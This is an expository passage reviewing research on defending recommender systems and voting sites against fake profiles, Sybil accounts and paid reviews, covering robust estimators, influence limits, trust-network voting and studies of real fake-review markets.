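Squaring the errors helps the attacker. An error of 3 points counts nine times as much as an error of 1, so training puts a lot of weight on fitting a 5 for a film that everyone else rated 2. There are two standard remedies. An *M-estimator* replaces the square with a function that grows more slowly once an error is large. *Least trimmed squares* keeps the square but leaves out a fixed share of the ratings, those with the largest errors. In practice, a program fits the model, drops the worst-fitting ratings, refits it, and repeats.

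As a simplified example, suppose the model predicts the same rating for every user. Ten real users have given a film three 1s, four 2s and three 3s, and fake accounts then add 5s. The M-estimator in this table squares errors only up to 1 point, and least trimmed squares drops about a third of the ratings.

| Method | Prediction with no fakes | With 5 fakes | With 15 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
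| M-estimator | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Least trimmed squares | 1.6 or 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

With five fake profiles, the M-estimator removes only about 30% of the shift in the average. It limits the influence of each false rating but never reduces it to zero, so the influence of several accounts still adds up. Trimming removes all five false ratings and recovers the average of the honest ones.

With 15 fakes, both remedies do worse than ordinary least squares. The false ratings are now the majority, so the honest ratings look like errors, and trimming discards eight of the ten honest ones. Matrix factorization usually trims across the whole table instead of film by film, but the same can happen there, because a film's numbers will fit whichever group of raters is larger. This is realistic for obscure items, because even a small attack can outnumber their real raters.

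The first column of the table shows how much error trimming can introduce when nobody is attacking. If the program has to drop three of the ten honest ratings, it drops either all the 1s or all the 3s, and the prediction is 0.4 too high or too low. An operator who knew the number of false ratings could trim exactly that many, but would then have much less need for a robust method.

Published results are consistent with this. Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl, in *Robust collaborative filtering* (2007), built a matrix factorization with M-estimators and concluded that these "do not add significant stability to recommendation", although their algorithm could still recommend better than existing ones. Both can be true because capping the pull of outliers works well against the errors of careless honest users, which go in all directions, but less well against an attacker's accounts, which all pull the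 same way.

Cheng and Hurley (2010), in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization*, report that trimming was more robust than least squares and M-estimators, and more accurate than earlier robust recommenders. Trimming honest ratings evidently doesn't have to reduce overall accuracy, perhaps because many of the dropped ratings are careless and carry little information.

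Both remedies depend on false ratings having large errors, and a careful attacker can avoid that. Suppose a model predicts a user's rating of a new film as 3 plus the user's taste for horror times the film's horror content. Honest ratings have put the film's horror content at 0.5. A fake account from an average attack shows no particular taste for horror, so the model predicts a 3, and the account's rating of 5 has an error of 2. A segment-attack account has given top ratings to famous horror films, so the model might assign it a horror taste of 2 and predict a 4. Its rating of 5 then has an error of only 1. Honest ratings often have errors that large (the average error in Williams's data was about 0.77), so the M-estimator gives this rating full weight and trimming will probably leave it in. With enough such accounts, the model's estimate of the film's horror content rises towards 1, and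 its prediction for real horror fans rises from 4 towards 5.

Disguising the fake profiles limits the attacker. A rating with a small error has little effect on the recommender, so the attack needs more accounts. The attack also works best on people who were already likely to enjoy the film, though a segment attack targets them anyway.

### A guarantee that improves as users rate more

Yan and Van Roy proved a limit on what fake profiles can do to a class of algorithms that use the profiles in the table to estimate how common each possible pattern of tastes is. To predict a user's next rating, these algorithms find the patterns that fit the user's ratings so far, then average the ratings those patterns imply.

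An algorithm in this family is *linear* if merging two sets of profiles, A and B, simply averages what it would have learned from each:

learned(A and B) = [size(A) × learned(A) + size(B) × learned(B)] ÷ [size(A) + size(B)]

If a share r of the profiles is fake, the algorithm learns a mixture of what it would have learned from honest users, with weight 1 − r, and what it learns from the fakes, with weight r. Each new rating from a real user is evidence about which part describes that user better. If the fake part predicts badly, it loses weight, and later predictions improve.

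The theorem measures distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it compares the prediction with the fakes in the table to the prediction without them. Averaged over the first n items that a user rates,

distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

The bound holds even if the attacker coordinates the fakes, knows the algorithm and sees every honest rating. It also implies that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in the predictions is at most √[ln(1/(1 − r)) ÷ 2n]. This table converts that limit to points on a five-point scale.

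| Items the user has rated | 1% of profiles fake | 10% fake | 50% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| 22 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Yan and Van Roy give the example of a system that predicts whether users will like products and is right 80% of the time. If 10% of its data is false, it can still be right 75% of the time by having new users rate 21 products before it recommends anything.

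A user-based recommender has no such guarantee because a fake can make bad predictions and still keep its place among the neighbours. Yan and Van Roy show this with a small example. All honest users agree about every product, but each has left some products unrated. The attacker copies every honest profile and fills in the blanks with the opposite of the honest opinion. When the recommender predicts a new user's rating of the next product, a third of the nearest neighbours are honest, a third are copies that happen to agree with them, and a third are copies that give the wrong answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, it predicts 2/3 where the right answer is 1. The root-mean-square distortion stays at 0.24 however many products the user rates, because every honest neighbour has a copy that is just as similar to the user. A linear algorithm with the same share of fakes is guaranteed to do better than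 that from the seventh rating on.

They also tested the theory on 5,000 Netflix users' ratings of 500 films, with 4,000 users supplying the honest data and 1,000 held back for testing. Fake profiles made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. Each gave top ratings to the same randomly chosen half of the films and imitated real ratings for the rest. The linear algorithm was *kernel density estimation*, which in effect treats every profile as a neighbour but divides its weight by about five for each point of disagreement on each film. Its distortion stayed below the bound throughout, as did that of *naive Bayes*, which sorts users into groups with similar tastes and behaves like a linear algorithm when it has enough data. The distortion of a method with ten nearest neighbours far exceeded the bound.

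Robustness didn't reduce accuracy in this comparison. For users with many ratings, naive Bayes had the smallest prediction errors of the three methods and nearest-neighbour had the largest. But Yan and Van Roy call the accuracy of all three reasonable rather than competitive with Netflix's own system, so the test doesn't show whether the best recommenders could gain the same protection without losing accuracy.

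Kernel density estimation protects users with short histories partly by counting people who haven't rated the target, whom a user-based recommender ignores. It treats them as having no known opinion, which pulls the prediction towards the middle of the scale. Yan and Van Roy give an example in which half the honest users rate everything 1 and half rate nothing. The attacker adds an equal number of profiles, half of which rate everything 0 and half of which rate nothing. The nearest-neighbour prediction for a new user falls from 1 to 0.5, while the kernel prediction falls only from about 0.75 to 0.5. However, the kernel prediction was too low before the attack, since every honest user who had an opinion gave a 1. The method would also underrate an excellent film that few people have seen.

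The theorem's main weakness is that it limits average distortion, whereas most attackers care about one item. Multiplying both sides of the bound by n shows that the total distortion across all of a user's predictions can't exceed ln(1/(1 − r)), however many items the user rates. The attacker can concentrate all of that distortion on a single prediction. If the fakes copy real profiles exactly except on the target item, the user's other ratings give no evidence against them, and their weight stays at r. With 10% fakes, the prediction for a film that honest users rate 2 rises to 2.3, whether the user has rated five films or five hundred.

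That is still a small shift for a very large attack, but the bound also averages over users. If 2% of real users are horror fans and an attacker adds 1% fake profiles, all imitating horror fans, about a third of the profiles that match a real horror fan are fake. A prediction of 3 for the target would rise to about 3.7 for these users and barely change for anyone else. Yan and Van Roy say that their algorithms offer no guarantee for any individual product. They chose an average because an operator doesn't know how many manipulators there are or what they want. That is a fair reason if the aim is to protect the service as a whole, but an average gives less assurance to someone whose book a competitor has targeted.

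### Training against small disturbances

More recent work on robust recommenders often uses *adversarial training*, which applies damaging changes to the model while it is still learning. An early version, adversarial personalized ranking (APR), minimizes

L(θ) + λ × max L(θ + δ), where the maximum is over all changes δ no larger than ε

Here θ stands for all the numbers that represent users and items, and the loss L is low when the items people chose score higher than the ones they didn't. Each training step first finds the change of size ε that would harm the rankings most, then adjusts θ so that the rankings stay accurate both with and without that change. Researchers call this a *min-max* objective because training minimizes the greatest harm that a limited change can do.

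For example, suppose a user with the numbers (1, 0.5) chose a film with the numbers (2, 1), which scores 2.5. An attacker's target has the numbers (1.5, 1.2) and scores 2.1. A change of size 0.3 in the target's numbers can raise its score to at most 2.44, which leaves the chosen film ahead. A change of size 0.5 can raise it to 2.66, which puts the target first. Training with ε = 0.5 would push the two scores further apart. Fake profiles promote an item by changing its numbers, so a wider gap should mean that the attacker needs more of them. But no formula converts ε into a number of accounts, so this assurance is weaker than Yan and Van Roy's bound.

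*Robust Recommender System* (2023), a survey whose later revisions cover newer methods, describes several refinements. SharpCF reduces computation. Two methods from 2024 vary the size of the disturbance from user to user. Vulnerability-aware training, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024), takes account of how vulnerable each user is and aims to strengthen the defence without making recommendations worse. The other method, PamaCF, comes from *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024).

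PamaCF improved recommendation accuracy. Recall@20, the share of the items a user went on to choose that appear in the top 20, was 13.84% higher on average than for the same recommender without the defence. NDCG@20, which also rises when those items are ranked nearer the top, was 22.04% higher. These gains are relative, so a recall of 10% would become about 11.4%. APR and SharpCF also improved recommendations in the same tests. One likely reason is that most users have rated few items, and training with disturbances keeps the model from fitting those few ratings too closely.

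The detectors in the comparison, GraphRfi and LLM4Dec, did worse on this measure. They misclassified some accounts and made recommendations less accurate. Methods that don't classify users have the advantage of avoiding such errors. But recall and NDCG, like the mean absolute error, can hide an attack on a single item, so a defender also needs the target item's hit ratio before and after the defence.

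The survey also covers *adversarial poisoning training*, in which the operator adds invented profiles of its own to dilute the attacker's, with ratings chosen to reduce the recommender's overall error. But the operator doesn't know which existing ratings are false, so the error it reduces presumably includes error on the attacker's ratings. This should matter little when fake ratings are rare, but more for an obscure item whose ratings are mostly fake.

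### How much of this other researchers have confirmed

Mehta and colleagues found that their own M-estimator method added little stability, and Cheng and Hurley found that trimming worked better than M-estimators. The evidence for trimming comes from the people who proposed it.

The evidence for robustness is somewhat broader for asymptotically linear algorithms, the class that includes naive Bayes. Yan and Van Roy report that earlier studies tested recommenders based on principal component analysis and on a related statistical model, and found them relatively robust. Both kinds of recommender belong to the class under certain assumptions about the data. The studies' agreement with the theorem is more convincing because they weren't designed to test it.

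The PamaCF experiments are an independent test of the adversarial training methods APR and SharpCF, at least of the claim that they improve recommendations. The evidence that PamaCF outperforms both comes from its own inventors.

Even independent tests usually run attacks designed for a different recommender. Sundar and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested shilling attacks on nearest-neighbour systems. A method can pass such a test because the attack doesn't suit it. Cheng and Hurley raised this objection to other people's robust recommenders in 2009, but it applies equally to their own trimming method, which would need a test against profiles designed to have errors just small enough to survive the trim.

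## Can an attacker's influence be limited however many accounts it opens?

Yan and Van Roy's theorem bounds the damage that fake profiles can do when they make up a given share of all profiles, but an attacker who can open accounts freely controls that share. *Sybil-resistant aggregation* combines ratings so that opening more accounts gives an attacker little or no extra influence. This would be easy if the system could tell which accounts belong to separate people.

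Douceur asked what it would take to tell them apart without a trusted authority. Two accounts can prove directly that they are separate parties only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. He proved four limits on this approach:

- An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants. A puzzle that an old laptop can solve won't stop someone with a data centre.
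- The system has to test everyone at once. Otherwise the attacker solves a puzzle for one account, then reuses the same machine for the next, and there is no limit on the number of accounts.
- If ten existing members can vouch for a new one, ten colluding attackers can vouch for as many fakes as they like.
- Members who vouch for others must also run their tests at the same time. If 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times and ten vouchers are enough, an attacker with one ordinary computer can pass as 100 participants.

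These limits are why Douceur thought that large systems need a central authority.

Cheng and Friedman (2005) found a related problem in reputation systems. In Traupman's summary, any *symmetric* system is theoretically vulnerable to Sybil attacks. A system is symmetric if an account's score depends only on the pattern of ratings around it, not on how the account is labelled. Suppose Ann has the best reputation among 1,000 users. An attacker opens 1,000 accounts and has them rate one another exactly as the original users do. One of the fakes is now in the same position as Ann, so a symmetric system has to give it the same score.

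A system can limit an attacker's influence by treating some account as special. According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric systems are Sybil-proof. In a recommender, the natural choice for the special account is that of the person about to receive the recommendation. The attacker can copy everyone else but can't control what this person thinks of an item after trying it.

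### Making each account earn its influence

The *influence limiter* uses this person's later ratings to decide how much influence everyone else should have. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), compare it to a prediction market, where traders profit if they move the price in the right direction and lose money if they move it in the wrong one. For each user, the algorithm keeps a separate record of every rater and works as follows:

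1. A new rater starts with a small allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will tolerate.
2. When the rater rates an item, the recommender works out how far this would move the user's prediction. It then shrinks the move so that, if the rating turns out to be misleading, the added error can't exceed the rater's allowance.
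3. If the user later rates the item, the algorithm checks whether the rater's contribution brought the prediction closer to the truth. Any reduction in error increases the rater's allowance, and any increase in error reduces it.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and the damage is the increase in squared error. With c = 1 and n = 100, a new rater's allowance is 0.01. The prediction for an item is 0.5, and the rater's praise would normally raise it to 0.9. If the user rated the item 0, that change would increase the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81, far more than the allowance permits, so the limiter lets the prediction rise only to about 0.51. If the user rates the item 1, moving the prediction to 0.51 reduces the squared error by about 0.01, and the rater's allowance nearly doubles.

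This table follows a rater who is right every time, assuming that each item starts with a prediction of 0.5.

| Helpful ratings so far | Allowance | Prediction after the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.140 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.249 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.413 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.628 | 0.90 |

An account that lies from the start does 0.01 of damage and then has no influence. An account that gives seven helpful ratings before it lies can do 0.56 of damage at once, but by then it has removed about 0.62 of error. Either way, its net damage is at most 0.01, so 100 such accounts can't do more than 1 in total. An account gains almost no influence by copying other people's accurate ratings, because a copy that arrives after the originals barely changes the prediction.

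Resnick and Sami prove this bound for any order of ratings and any number of honest raters, under mild technical assumptions. They also show that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly.

The bound covers net damage to one user across all items, so it doesn't protect any particular item. In the example, 56 new accounts that praise the same item one after another could still raise its prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. The operator can prevent this by choosing a smaller c. With c = 0.01, all 100 accounts together could raise the prediction only to 0.51.

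The bound also covers only the immediate effect of a rating. Collaborative filtering uses old ratings to interpret new ones, so a false rating could distort later predictions without using up any of the attacker's allowance. Resnick and Sami left this problem for future work. They think it is more serious for recommenders than for markets because attackers can often predict how a well-known algorithm will respond.

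### What honest raters lose

A smaller c, or a larger n, makes honest raters wait longer for their influence. Increasing protection a hundredfold by cutting c from 1 to 0.01 only doubles the number of helpful ratings the rater in the table needs to reach full influence, from seven to 14. Preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 has the same effect, because only the ratio n/c matters.

Resnick and Sami proved that the total information the limiter discards from an honest person's ratings is at most proportional to log(n/c). Because the total is bounded, the loss matters little for someone who rates hundreds of films. But someone who stops after five contributes very little, since even the fifth rating moves the prediction only to 0.62 instead of 0.9.

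Their second result is that every scheme with this kind of guarantee has a loss of the same order in the worst case. The proof uses attackers who guess. If 1,000 accounts each flip a coin to decide whether to praise or criticize each item, about one will be right ten times in a row. Ten correct ratings therefore can't show that an account is informed if the attacker might have 1,000 accounts, and 20 wouldn't be enough if the attacker might have a million. A system that limits the lucky guesser also has to limit an honest rater with the same record.

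A useful recommender therefore cannot resist an unlimited number of accounts, because it would have to ignore all honest ratings. The operator has to choose a maximum number of accounts to defend against, but that number can be very large with a modest loss of information from honest ratings.

### DSybil and the value of a few prolific voters

In *DSybil* (2009), Yu, Shi and colleagues objected that the influence limiter's analysis assumes everyone rates every item in a fixed order. They designed their own method for sites like Digg, where readers voted for news stories they liked and most voted on only a few. In their model, each story is either good or bad for one reader, here called Alice.

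DSybil gives every voter a trust score that depends only on Alice's feedback and starts at 0. If the voters for a story have a combined trust of at least 1, the story is *overwhelming*, and DSybil recommends any such story. If there are none, it recommends a story at random. Trust then changes in one of three ways:

- If Alice likes a story that was not overwhelming, its voters with no trust share 0.5 equally, and then the trust of every voter for it doubles.
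- If she dislikes a story, the trust of everyone who voted for it halves.
- If she likes an overwhelming story, nothing changes.

Suppose Alice likes a randomly chosen story with 50 voters, including Bob. Each voter gets 0.01 in trust, which doubles to 0.02. After six more such stories, Bob's trust is 1.28 and his vote alone is enough to recommend a story. If a million Sybils had also voted for the first story, Bob would have started with about 0.000001 and would have needed 20 more such stories instead of six.

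The third rule prevents Sybils from gaining trust by voting for obvious hits. When a story is overwhelming, Alice would have seen it anyway, so one more vote for it doesn't help her. The rule can also make it harder for honest voters to gain trust, because attackers can make good stories overwhelming before new voters have earned any.

The expected number of bad stories that Alice reads is at most

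(1 + 2p) ÷ (p × f) × D × log₂(4(W + M))

with the logarithm rounded up. Here p is the share of candidate stories that are good, W is the largest number of honest votes on any story, and M is the largest number of Sybil votes on any story. D is the *dimension*, the smallest number of people with Alice's taste whose votes cover a share f of the good stories.

The bound holds even if an attacker uses an unlimited number of accounts over time, because M is only the number that vote on any one story. This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami, since the loss still grows with M, although very slowly. Yu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than a constant multiple of D × log M in their setting. It might seem sensible for DSybil to always recommend the story whose voters have the most trust, even when no story is overwhelming, but the loss would then grow in direct proportion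 to M.

The bound is useful only if D is small. To check whether it is, Yu and colleagues collected a year of Digg votes, about 45 million from 497,000 users on 36,000 stories. They assumed that a random 1% of users shared Alice's taste. Fewer than five of those people were enough to cover 60% of the stories, because some Digg users voted much more often than others. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken about 240 people.

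This also means that the system is better protected when honest people vote more often than when there are more of them. If each honest person votes twice as often, D roughly halves, and so does the bound. Doubling the number of honest people, with the same voting habits, would reduce the logarithm by only about 1.

Yu and colleagues then calculated the worst case if Alice reads 20 stories a day, chosen from 100 good and 100 bad ones.

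| Situation | Share of bad stories among those she reads |
|---|---|
| No attack | 1.3% |
| Up to 1,000 Sybil votes per story | Under 6% |
| Up to 10 billion Sybil votes per story | About 12% |
| The same, starting after Alice's first day | About 6% |
| The same, starting after her first month | About 4% |

For comparison, an average story had 1,239 honest votes. The figures for attacks are upper limits, and the attacks that Yu and colleagues ran did less damage. But the test was partly artificial, because Digg didn't publish negative votes, so Yu and colleagues treated every real story as good and invented the bad ones. People who share a taste may also vote for the same stories more often than a random 1% of users do, which would leave more stories uncovered and raise D.

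DSybil also needs a reader who stays long enough to give plenty of feedback, and it can't yet handle five-star ratings. Yu and colleagues say it doesn't suit Netflix or Amazon for that reason.

### Counting votes through a network of friends

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that uses links between people who trust each other to limit fake votes, even for a new visitor who has given no feedback. An attacker can open any number of accounts and link them to one another, but a link from a real person to one of these accounts, called an *attack edge*, requires that person's agreement.

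SumUp collects votes at one trusted account, the *collector*. A vote counts only if it can travel along trust links from the voter to the collector, and each link can carry a limited number of votes. If every link could carry one vote, 10,000 Sybils behind a single attack edge could deliver only one vote. But a collector with four friends could receive only four votes in total, however many honest people voted.

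The links near the collector therefore need more capacity. The collector hands out roughly as many tickets as the votes it expects. If it has six tickets and two friends, each friend gets three, keeps one and passes the other two to people one step further away, who do the same until the tickets run out. A link can carry one vote plus one for each ticket that passed along it. Links that no ticket reaches can carry only one vote. Most attack edges should be among these, because the tickets reach only a small part of a large network.

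Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on a network of 446,000 YouTube users, to which they added 100 attack edges. When fewer than 1% of honest users voted, SumUp counted over 90% of their votes and about one fake vote per attack edge.

That is an average over randomly chosen collectors, and an unlucky collector can do much worse. When one of a collector's four links was an attack edge, the attacker cast 800 fake votes, compared with 400 honest ones. SumUp then uses negative feedback to reduce the capacity of the links that carried bad votes. After the collector reported the fake votes on one item, the attacker could cast only 97 on the next.

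They also applied SumUp to Digg's real votes, with the site's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector. It counted fewer than half of the votes for about 800 articles that Digg had marked as popular. They inspected 30 of these articles and found signs of manipulation in half, such as large numbers of voters who had registered on the day the article appeared. They found no obvious attack in the other half.

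Most of these articles stood out because their votes came from outside the main connected part of Digg's network, which contained only about 15% of its accounts. An attacker who hadn't made any connections would produce this pattern, but so would a genuine reader who never followed anyone.

### When fake accounts have real friends

A limit of one vote per attack edge doesn't help much if the attacker has many attack edges. Yu and colleagues give an example in the DSybil paper. Suppose a site has a million users with ten links each, and 1% of them, or 10,000, vote on a typical item. An attacker who takes over 1,000 accounts, or 0.1% of the total, gains up to 10,000 attack edges. Even under SumUp's limit, the attacker could then cast as many votes as the honest users.

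Other defences use the same kind of network to decide which accounts to accept. SybilGuard and its successor, *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008), use random walks that start at one account and repeatedly move to a randomly chosen contact. If few links connect honest accounts to fake ones, a short walk that starts among honest accounts will probably stay there. Walks from two honest accounts are therefore likely to meet, while a walk from a fake account usually stays among other fake accounts. The later SybilRank ranks accounts by how easily short walks from trusted accounts reach them.

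In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and a fourth method, SybilInfer. They built an artificial network of two communities with 256 members each and only a few links between them, and placed the trusted account in one community. All four methods ranked the members of that community above everyone else but agreed on little beyond that, so they were detecting who belonged to the trusted account's community.

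That works if all honest users form one well-connected group. But people in many real networks belong to separate communities, such as speakers of different languages, and a method of this kind can't easily tell an honest user from another community from a Sybil. The operator can either reject both or accept both. Viswanath and colleagues also showed that a few links to people near the trusted account can make an attack much more effective.

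The other assumption, that fake accounts find it hard to befriend real people, did not hold on the Chinese social network Renren, where researchers in 2011 found that many fake accounts were well connected to real users. If 10,000 Sybils each persuade one stranger to accept a friend request, the attacker has 10,000 attack edges and SumUp's limit no longer restricts the attacker. *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu) likewise reports that methods that limit the damage per link miss a simple kind of Sybil attack already seen on real sites.

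This is much less of a problem for the influence limiter and DSybil, which ignore friendships and judge accounts by whether their ratings turn out to be useful. But both need much more feedback.

### The price of an identity

All these limits work better when accounts are hard to open. The usual suggestion is for a trusted body to check them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and found that about half either proposed such certification or described the problem without solving it.

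Yu and colleagues noted in 2009 that each kind of check has a weakness. Passports and credit cards identify people reliably, but asking for them raises privacy concerns and drives users away. Text-message verification does little against an attacker who can get cheap phone accounts. Attackers can repost CAPTCHAs on their own website, where visitors solve them to get in. A fee would discourage the casual users whose ratings make a free service worthwhile.

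Computational puzzles burden honest users less, though solving one shows only that someone has a computer. DSybil would require puzzles only if a story received an enormous number of votes, such as a billion. Each account would then have to solve a one-minute puzzle every week, and casting 10 billion votes on a story would take about a million hijacked computers. In older puzzle schemes, honest users' total effort had to rise in proportion to the attacker's. *Peace Through Superior Puzzling* describes a scheme in which it grows only with √(TJ) + J, where T is the attacker's rate of effort and J is the rate at which honest users join. If T is 1,000,000 and J is 100, that is about 10,000, before multiplying by a constant.

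*Proof of personhood* aims to give each person exactly one credential, for example by scanning an iris, ideally without revealing the person's name. If it worked perfectly, nobody could open a second account, and the Sybil problem in Douceur's strict sense would disappear. As with any identity check, an attacker could still pay real people for their ratings or rent their accounts, but at a higher price. If an attack needs 500 accounts and each requires only a 10-cent phone number, the attacker pays $50. If the attacker must instead pay 500 different people $5 each, the price rises to $2,500. That would deter a prankster but might be a small part of a film's advertising budget.

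The influence limiter and DSybil still work against paid raters, because both evaluate a rating by whether the user who receives the recommendation later agrees with that rating. Yu and colleagues count bribed and stolen accounts as Sybils. But an attacker who rents or buys an established account also gets the trust its owner has earned. In the influence limiter example, someone with seven helpful ratings could sell the account to a buyer who then does 0.56 of damage with a single rating. The guarantee still holds, because it subtracts the seller's earlier help from the buyer's damage, but the user is worse off than without the sale.

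DSybil limits this more tightly. No voter's trust can reach 2, so a rented account acting alone can cause at most one bad recommendation for each reader before its trust falls below 1. An attacker could instead try to buy the few prolific voters that the dimension depends on. But when Yu and colleagues removed the 100 heaviest voters from the Digg data, about five of the remaining people with Alice's taste could still cover most of the stories.

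## Do results from simulated attacks hold for real fraud?

Most of the detection rates in the earlier sections come from experiments that plant fake profiles in a public data set and assume every original user is honest, as Williams and Sundar and colleagues did with MovieLens. Only the labels on the planted profiles are certain.

### When some of the original users are shills

Unlabelled fraud in the original data makes a detector's precision look too low and its recall too high. In the earlier example, the detector caught all nine planted fakes and also flagged 28 of the 943 original users, so its measured precision was 24% and its measured recall was 100%. Suppose nine of the original users were really shills, and the detector flagged five of them. Then 14 of its 37 flags were correct, which makes the true precision 38%, and it caught 14 of 18 shills, which makes the true recall 78%.

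A supervised detector also trains on the real shills as examples of honest behaviour, and the test then counts the detector as correct when it accepts accounts like theirs. Reported precision can be too high because researchers choose how many fakes to plant, and they often plant more than a real service would have.

The risk of mistaking dishonest accounts for honest ones depends on the data. Lam and Riedl found no sign of shilling on MovieLens. Hooi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues ran tests on data from Amazon, where sellers have money at stake. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) estimates that, in a collection of Amazon reviews from 2023, about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases belongs to a pattern that suggests organized recruitment. If that is even roughly right, many of the accounts treated as honest in such data are not.

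Planted fakes also carry traces of the program that generated them, such as the identical profile lengths that probably made detection easier in Williams's tests. A detector can learn to recognize these traces instead of the fraud, and then miss a real attacker who leaves different ones. Testing the detector on fakes from a different source would show whether this has happened.

### Paid-for reviews and Yelp's filtered reviews

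In the clearest test of this kind, *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid 400 online workers $1 each to write a glowing review of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. They compared these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, which they assumed were genuine. Most human judges did no better than chance, but a classifier using words and pairs of adjacent words was right almost 90% of the time.

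Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried the same method on reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants from Yelp. Yelp hides reviews that its software considers suspicious but lets the public read them, so Mukherjee and colleagues could use the hidden reviews as examples of fakes. They also tried five features of the reviewer's behaviour:

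- the largest number of reviews the person posted in one day
- the share of their reviews that gave four or five stars
- the average length of their reviews
- how far their ratings were from other people's ratings of the same business
- how similar their two most similar reviews were

The table shows the accuracy of each method. Every test used equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews, so guessing would score 50%.

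| What the classifier used | Paid-for hotel reviews | Yelp hotels | Yelp restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 87.8% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Words and word pairs | 88.8% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Reviewer behaviour | – | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Behaviour, words and word pairs | – | 84.8% | 86.1% |

The paid workers have no behaviour scores because each wrote a single review for the experiment. When Mukherjee and colleagues matched the original set-up more closely, using only four- and five-star reviews of popular hotels, text alone still reached only 67.6%.

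They then trained the classifier on the paid-for reviews and tested it on Yelp's. Accuracy was between 52.7% and 54.9%, only slightly better than guessing, even when both sets of reviews described the same 20 hotels. The classifier had learned how workers write when they are paid a dollar to review a hotel, which barely helped it predict which reviews Yelp would hide.

A comparison of vocabulary helps explain the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much word frequencies differed between fake and genuine reviews, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no words in common). The paid-for reviews scored 0.27, while Yelp's hidden reviews scored 0.12 for hotels and 0.10 for restaurants. The hidden reviews used mostly the same words as other reviews but overused a few, such as "us", "price", "feel" and "nice". Mukherjee and colleagues think that people with a real interest in promoting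 a business try harder to sound convincing and overdo it slightly.

The behaviour results are harder to interpret because Yelp's filter supplied the labels. McGee reports in *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts* that Yelp admits the filter misses some fake reviews and hides some genuine ones. Kamerer found in *Understanding the Yelp review filter* that facts about the reviewer strongly predict whether the filter hides a review, while facts about the review do not. The filter hides far more reviews by occasional, isolated reviewers than by prolific ones. If it relies on behaviour, a classifier that also uses behaviour will match its labels whether or not the hidden reviews are fake.

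Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the filter's labels are mostly trustworthy, partly because hidden reviews are correlated with abnormal behaviour. But that correlation would also appear if the filter penalized such behaviour and was often wrong. The 83% is therefore good evidence of how Yelp's filter works, but weaker evidence of how well behaviour reveals fraud. The text classifier's failure is easier to trust, although errors in Yelp's labels may explain some of it.

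Testing on equal numbers of hidden and visible reviews also makes all these results look better than they would in practice. Yelp hid only about 14% of the reviews. At that rate, about half of the restaurant reviews flagged by the best classifier would be ones that Yelp had left visible.

### The market for fake Amazon reviews

Researchers can identify fake reviews without relying on a platform's filter by observing people buying them. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. They found about 23 such groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each. A version of the study is also the first chapter of He's dissertation, *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023).

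A seller posts a picture of a product and gives interested members search terms. The reviewer searches Amazon for the product, buys it, posts a five-star review, and gets the price back through PayPal. Sellers also offered a commission on about 15% of the products, which averaged $6.24. Most of these reviewers are real people with real purchase histories, not Sybil identities.

Research assistants picked products from the groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and recorded when each seller started and stopped recruiting. He and colleagues collected about 1,500 products whose sellers had tried to buy reviews and compared them with 2,714 similar products from the same search results.

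The products whose sellers bought fake reviews were quite different from the targets in most simulations. Only 94 were in their first month on Amazon, and the median product already had 45 reviews and a rating of 4.5 stars. Sellers bought only positive reviews, according to the follow-up study by He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure*. A nuke attack, which uses fake negative reviews, was a poor investment in this market because the seller had to pay the full price of a competitor's product for each review, while the benefit was spread over every other competitor.

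Pushing a product can be cheap. He and colleagues calculate how many extra sales pay for one fake review, after production costs, taxes and fees. A $25 product needs 2.4 extra sales if it costs $15 to make, and 8.1 if it costs $20. Fake reviews therefore pay off soonest for products with large profit margins, which can include cheaply made ones.

After recruitment began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of reviews per week nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Some of those extra sales were the paid reviewers' own purchases. These may account for a large part of the increase, since weekly reviews and weekly sales rose by about the same number.

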